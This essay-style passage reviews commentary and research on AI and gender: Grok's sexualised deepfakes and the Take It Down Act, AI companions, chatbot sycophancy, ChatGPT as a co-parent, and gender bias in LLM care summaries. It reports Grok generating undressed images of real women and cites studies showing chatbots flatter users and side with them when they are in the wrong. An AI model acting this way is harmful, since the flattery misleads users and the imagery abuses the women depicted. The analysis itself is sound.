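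In *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, Fedorczyk (2026) argues that developers should build safeguards in from the start instead of adding them after a scandal. The Grok episode supports this, since a restriction introduced on 14 January could have been in place on 29 December. Built-in safeguards would do little about tools without a responsible operator. Most of the downloadable models in *Deepfakes on Demand* were on one site, Civitai, even though its terms of service ostensibly forbid such content.

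Musk and Trump have both called attempts to regulate X an attack on free speech, according to PBS's *When AI Harassment Goes Mainstream* (2026). This objection is unconvincing in the typical Grok case, because X's own rules already forbade non-consensual nudity and Trump had signed a law against publishing it. The objection is stronger in less typical cases, such as ridicule of public figures. A reader commenting on Talking Points Memo's *Will Musk’s Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images* admitted to using Grok to put Musk in a Nazi uniform or a scanty bikini. A rule against every unflattering edit of a real person would protect women from strangers, but it would also protect billionaires from this kind of ridicule.

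Wrongful removal is a more serious worry. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the Take It Down Act's short deadline, large fines and immunity for mistaken removals encourage platforms to delete whatever anyone reports. She fears for trans people, sex workers whose content is consensual, and political speech. Trump gave critics some evidence for their concerns when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself.

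Supporters can answer that platforms left to themselves remove too little, and the Michigan audit supports them. But it also supports Pfefferkorn. The 25 copyright complaints that X acted on quickly came from women who did not exist, and X suspended five accounts in response. A fair way to appeal would reduce this risk, but the Act doesn't require one. Sex workers have a stake on both sides because they need platforms to remove faked pictures of them quickly and leave their real ones up. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes a British sex worker who felt sick when she found a faked picture of herself kissing a celebrity.

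While the bill was before Congress, the Electronic Frontier Foundation also objected that a legal duty to find copies of a reported image might push services with end-to-end encryption to weaken it or scan messages on people's phones, because they can't see what their users send. The duty begins only when someone reports an image and does not require general scanning, but a cautious company might scan anyway to avoid a fine. Congress could have removed the doubt by explicitly exempting encrypted messages.

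Pfefferkorn also expects selective enforcement, with X facing little consequence because of its closeness to the Trump administration while less favoured platforms hurry to comply. A law that relies on one federal agency offers no good way to prevent this. Private lawsuits would help because victims could sue regardless of what the FTC decided, which is probably the best argument for the DEFIANCE Act. European regulators are also outside Washington's control.

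A takedown duty also can't reach every fake. Indicator points out that many circulate in private groups and in disappearing messages that the victim never sees. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one website that apparently honours no removal requests under either the DMCA or the Take It Down Act, and another that accepts requests but whose posts vanish within days, probably before a request could take effect. Li notes that even on a cooperative platform, the victim has to search for, document and report the pictures, then start again when they turn up elsewhere.

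The criminal part of the Act matters more for private abuse than the 48-hour deadline does. The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, who sent AI-generated harassment to at least six women. According to Court Watch's *Fake Images and Real Victims*, he had been texting one woman to comfort her about the harassment and offered to keep his phone on so she could always reach him.

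## AI companions, flattering chatbots and gender bias, 2023 to 2026

Deepfakes harm the people they depict, but AI companions usually don't resemble anyone in particular, so critics worry mostly about how much users come to depend on them and how those users might treat other people afterwards. Mahdawi discussed dependence in an August 2025 column, *Did the system update ruin your boyfriend?*, about people whose romantic partners run on ChatGPT.

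OpenAI had just released GPT-5, and some users found that their companions had become less warm, loving and talkative. One wrote on the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI that a partner called Elian now sounded flat, "as if he's started playing himself". Another compared the change to coming home and finding the furniture smashed. Mahdawi opens the column like a story of bereavement, then reveals that a system update took the loved one away. She acknowledges that many readers will find it odd to believe in a relationship with a language model, but says more and more people are forming such attachments.

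The joke depends on the fact that a company owns one of the partners in these relationships. OpenAI answered the complaints by promising a warmer GPT-5 and letting paying subscribers return to the older model, GPT-4o. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so some people who had subscribed to keep a partner lost that partner anyway.

### Who has an AI partner

Some users roughly fit the usual picture of AI romance, a lonely man with an obedient girlfriend. *Love in the time of AI* (Hughes, 2026) describes Lamar, a young British man whose girlfriend cheated on him with his best friend. He began confiding in a chatbot, Julia, because he wanted something more predictable, and now plans to spend his life with her.

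Other users don't fit this pattern. The sociologist James Muldoon interviewed people with AI companions for his book *Love Machines*. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Cuddling up to the computer*, they include a grieving daughter who built a gentler version of her difficult mother, and a middle-aged woman who uses an AI partner to explore her submissive sexual desires. The second case is hard to reconcile with any theory that companions exist to let men dominate women.

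Published figures seem to conflict on whether men or women use AI companions more. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that about one in five American adults has used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner. *Counterfeit Connections* (2025), a survey of nearly 3,000 adults by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, put the figure at 19% overall, and at 31% for young men and 23% for young women. But in AI researcher Simon Lermen's analysis of Reddit's AI-romance forums from January to September 2025, about 89% of the users whose gender was identifiable were women.

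Both results can be right. The survey counted anyone who had ever tried such a chatbot, even once out of curiosity, while the forums attract people who want to talk about a continuing relationship. More men may try an AI partner while more women stay with one, or women may be more willing to discuss it. Lermen's percentage also leaves out everyone who gave no clue to their gender.

Figures for whole apps are less useful here. Belshaw (2025), in *Thought Shrapnel*, quotes a blog's figure of 72% for the female share of Character.AI's users, while O'Farrell, in *Saving My AI Boyfriend*, says that 75% of the people on ChatGPT's mobile app were men. Most people use ChatGPT for things like homework and emails, so its overall balance of men and women is weak evidence of who uses it for romance. That balance has also shifted. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) inferred users' sex from their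 first names where it could, and found that slightly more than half of those users had typically female names by mid-2025.

Women are clearly a large share of people with AI partners, and probably a majority of those who discuss them in public. Many of them defend the practice. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which then had more than 27,000 members. About 10% described a relationship that developed unintentionally while using a chatbot for something else, and 6.5% described seeking one out. Roughly a quarter described a clear benefit, most often less loneliness or having support at any hour, and 9.5% reported emotional dependence. These were popular posts in a sympathetic forum, which probably favours happy stories.

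Some women on these forums say that men have cheated on them, or that their husband hardly speaks to them, and that the chatbot is better company. They know the chatbot isn't a person, so pointing that out doesn't answer their complaint about the men in their lives. Mahdawi's two usual explanations, misogyny and capitalism, would both apply here, because men's behaviour gives these women a reason to look elsewhere and a company sells them the alternative.

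It is unclear whether AI companions relieve loneliness for long. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent the most time on it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

### Do obliging companions teach men to expect obedience?

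In July 2025 xAI gave Grok's paying subscribers two animated companions. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* (2025) describes them as Ani, an anime-style woman, and Rudy, a foul-mouthed red panda. Elon Musk advertised Ani with a clip of her dancing in underwear, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*. He also said the companions would help people strengthen their real-world connections. Five months later Grok was generating images on X that showed real women undressed.

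Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns for safer products, suggested a simpler motive, telling The New York Times that companies know "emotional attachment means more engagement and more market share". In 2023, before Ani, the influencer Caryn Marjorie launched CarynAI, a voice chatbot modelled on herself that cost $1 a minute. She said it made nearly $72,000 in a week from 1,000 test users, which is an average of well over an hour each.

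Users' attachment to AI companions has not guaranteed a stable business. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. OpenAI planned to let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December 2025 but delayed the feature.

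Feminists objected to AI girlfriends before Grok had one. Context, which reported on CarynAI, quoted a critic who said that such products were arguably "an invitation to abuse" and could amplify harmful stereotypes about women and girls. The argument is that a companion has no wishes of its own and never needs to leave, so a man who spends hours giving it orders gets used to obedience and then expects it from women.

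Some men bring such expectations to female-voiced software. Nejra van Zalk, a design psychologist at Imperial College London, told The Persistent about a developer who tested an anxiety chatbot with a warm female voice. The men who signed up wanted to hear it talk dirty. This is a second-hand account of one trial, and it doesn't show that the chatbot caused the men's expectations, which they evidently already had.

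In an experiment reported in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 participants play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do fairly well if they cooperate but either can do better by betraying a partner who cooperates. The researchers labelled each partner as a human or an AI and varied the gender label. Participants were more inclined to exploit AI partners labelled female than human partners with the same label. They also distrusted AI partners labelled male more than human ones.

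This experiment shows that people apply ideas about gender to machines, and that they may feel freer to take advantage of a machine than of a person. The objection to AI girlfriends depends on the opposite effect, in which a habit formed with a machine changes how a man treats women. Such habits need not carry over, since many people who swear at machines are polite to their colleagues.

Researchers could test the claim directly by recruiting men who don't use companions, randomly giving some an obliging AI girlfriend and others one that sometimes refuses, and measuring their attitudes and behaviour towards women before and after several months. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. A survey that found more sexism among men with AI girlfriends would be much weaker evidence, because sexist men may be more likely to want one.

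The number of women with AI boyfriends also complicates the claim. If people with an agreeable AI partner learn to expect agreement, women should learn this too. Researchers have tested this broader idea, but with ordinary chatbots rather than companions.

### Flattery and power

Mahdawi's column *How will AI sycophancy change us? Early signs are not encouraging* (June 2026) connects sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, with power. Rulers and chief executives have long attracted flatterers, and often stop being told when they are wrong. A chatbot can put anyone with a phone in a similar position. The company that makes it also gains some power, because it decides how readily the chatbot agrees with millions of people.

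The best evidence is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026), published in Science. The researchers first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

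They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. Some participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a flattering or a more critical response. Others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to flatter them or not. In both cases, flattery left people more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the source more and were more willing to use it again.

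This is better evidence than a study of imagined conflicts alone, because some of the conversations were about real ones. But participants reported their intentions soon after the exchange, and people who feel vindicated then may still apologise days later. The experiments don't show how months of flattery affect a marriage.

Letters to Strangers, a mental health organisation, highlights the finding that flattery raised trust even when the researchers controlled for tone. Warmth alone therefore doesn't explain the results. The organisation illustrates the danger with an invented user who decides to be completely alone and a chatbot that replies, "Trust your instincts". A cooler reply with the same message would also fail to question the decision.

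This bears on the GPT-5 complaints. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a personality that would feel warmer but less annoying to most users than GPT-4o. If warmth and agreement are separate, a company could build a chatbot that is kind and still tells people when they are wrong. Users might not pay for it, though, since Cheng's participants preferred flattery.

Neither Cheng's experiments nor Ibrahim and colleagues' study of three weeks of chatbot use (May 2026) measured attitudes to women. The results on apologies are still relevant to couples. A man who is told by a chatbot that he was right in a row with his girlfriend will probably be slower to make up with her, and the same goes for a woman in a row with her boyfriend. This supports a general worry about flattery. To show that flattery harms women more, researchers would have to find that it affects men more strongly, or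 that women end up doing more of the apologising.

### ChatGPT as a co-parent

In *Momfluencers are co-parenting with AI. Is it better than a man?* (June 2026), Mahdawi writes about software that does chores for women. Momfluencers are mothers who build an online following by posting about family life. One claimed to have handed 97% of her mental load to ChatGPT. The mental load is the mental work of running a household, such as remembering that a child has outgrown her shoes or that the dentist needs to be booked.

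The satire is about who should do this work. The headline implicitly compares ChatGPT with a father, which is funny only because so many fathers leave the work to mothers. Praising the software as a breakthrough for women excuses those fathers.

Mahdawi supports this with Pew Research Center figures on housework and leisure. In Pew's 2023 analysis of American marriages, even when husband and wife earned about the same, wives did roughly two and a half hours more housework a week and two hours more caregiving, while husbands had about three and a half hours more leisure. The leisure figure is the most telling, because longer hours in a paid job might explain why a husband does less at home but can't explain why he also has more free time.

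Nobody can check the figure of 97%, and research on the mental load makes it hard to believe. Daminger (2019), in *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor*, interviewed members of 35 couples and divided this work into four parts: anticipating a need, identifying ways to meet it, deciding between them and monitoring the result. Women did more of it overall, especially the anticipating and monitoring. ChatGPT is good at listing options, such as five dinners without nuts. In ordinary use, someone still has to notice that the family needs dinner, tell the chatbot about the allergy and make sure the food gets cooked. If the mother does all that, she is still managing the work, and ChatGPT is only helping with part of it.

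An AI assistant is still worth having. A single mother has no partner to share the work with, and a married one may have asked her husband for years without success. Like the women with AI boyfriends, she can argue that the software helps now and the man may never change. Mahdawi's point still holds, because the husband ought to be doing half the work even if it is sensible for his wife to use ChatGPT. The risk is that he sees her coping and concludes that the problem is solved.

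### Bias in the software

The momfluencer column is about an unequal division of work within couples that AI did not cause. Software can add its own bias when it describes women's needs differently from men's. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this bias using the kind of notes that social workers write about people who may need help at home.

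Rickman took real records for 617 people receiving adult social care in England and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. Language models summarised both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men. In one example, the summary of a man's notes stressed his complicated medical history and poor mobility, while the summary of the same notes about a woman described her as independent despite her limitations.

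The couples who complained about Apple's credit card could see a difference but not its cause. Here, the design rules out differences in health as the cause, because both versions described the same health problems. The pattern could matter a great deal in practice, because a council may offer a woman less care if it reads that she is managing well.

Rickman did not show that any woman had lost care in this way, or that English councils were using Gemma. Summaries of the same records by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women. A council could therefore avoid at least this bias by running the same test before choosing a model.
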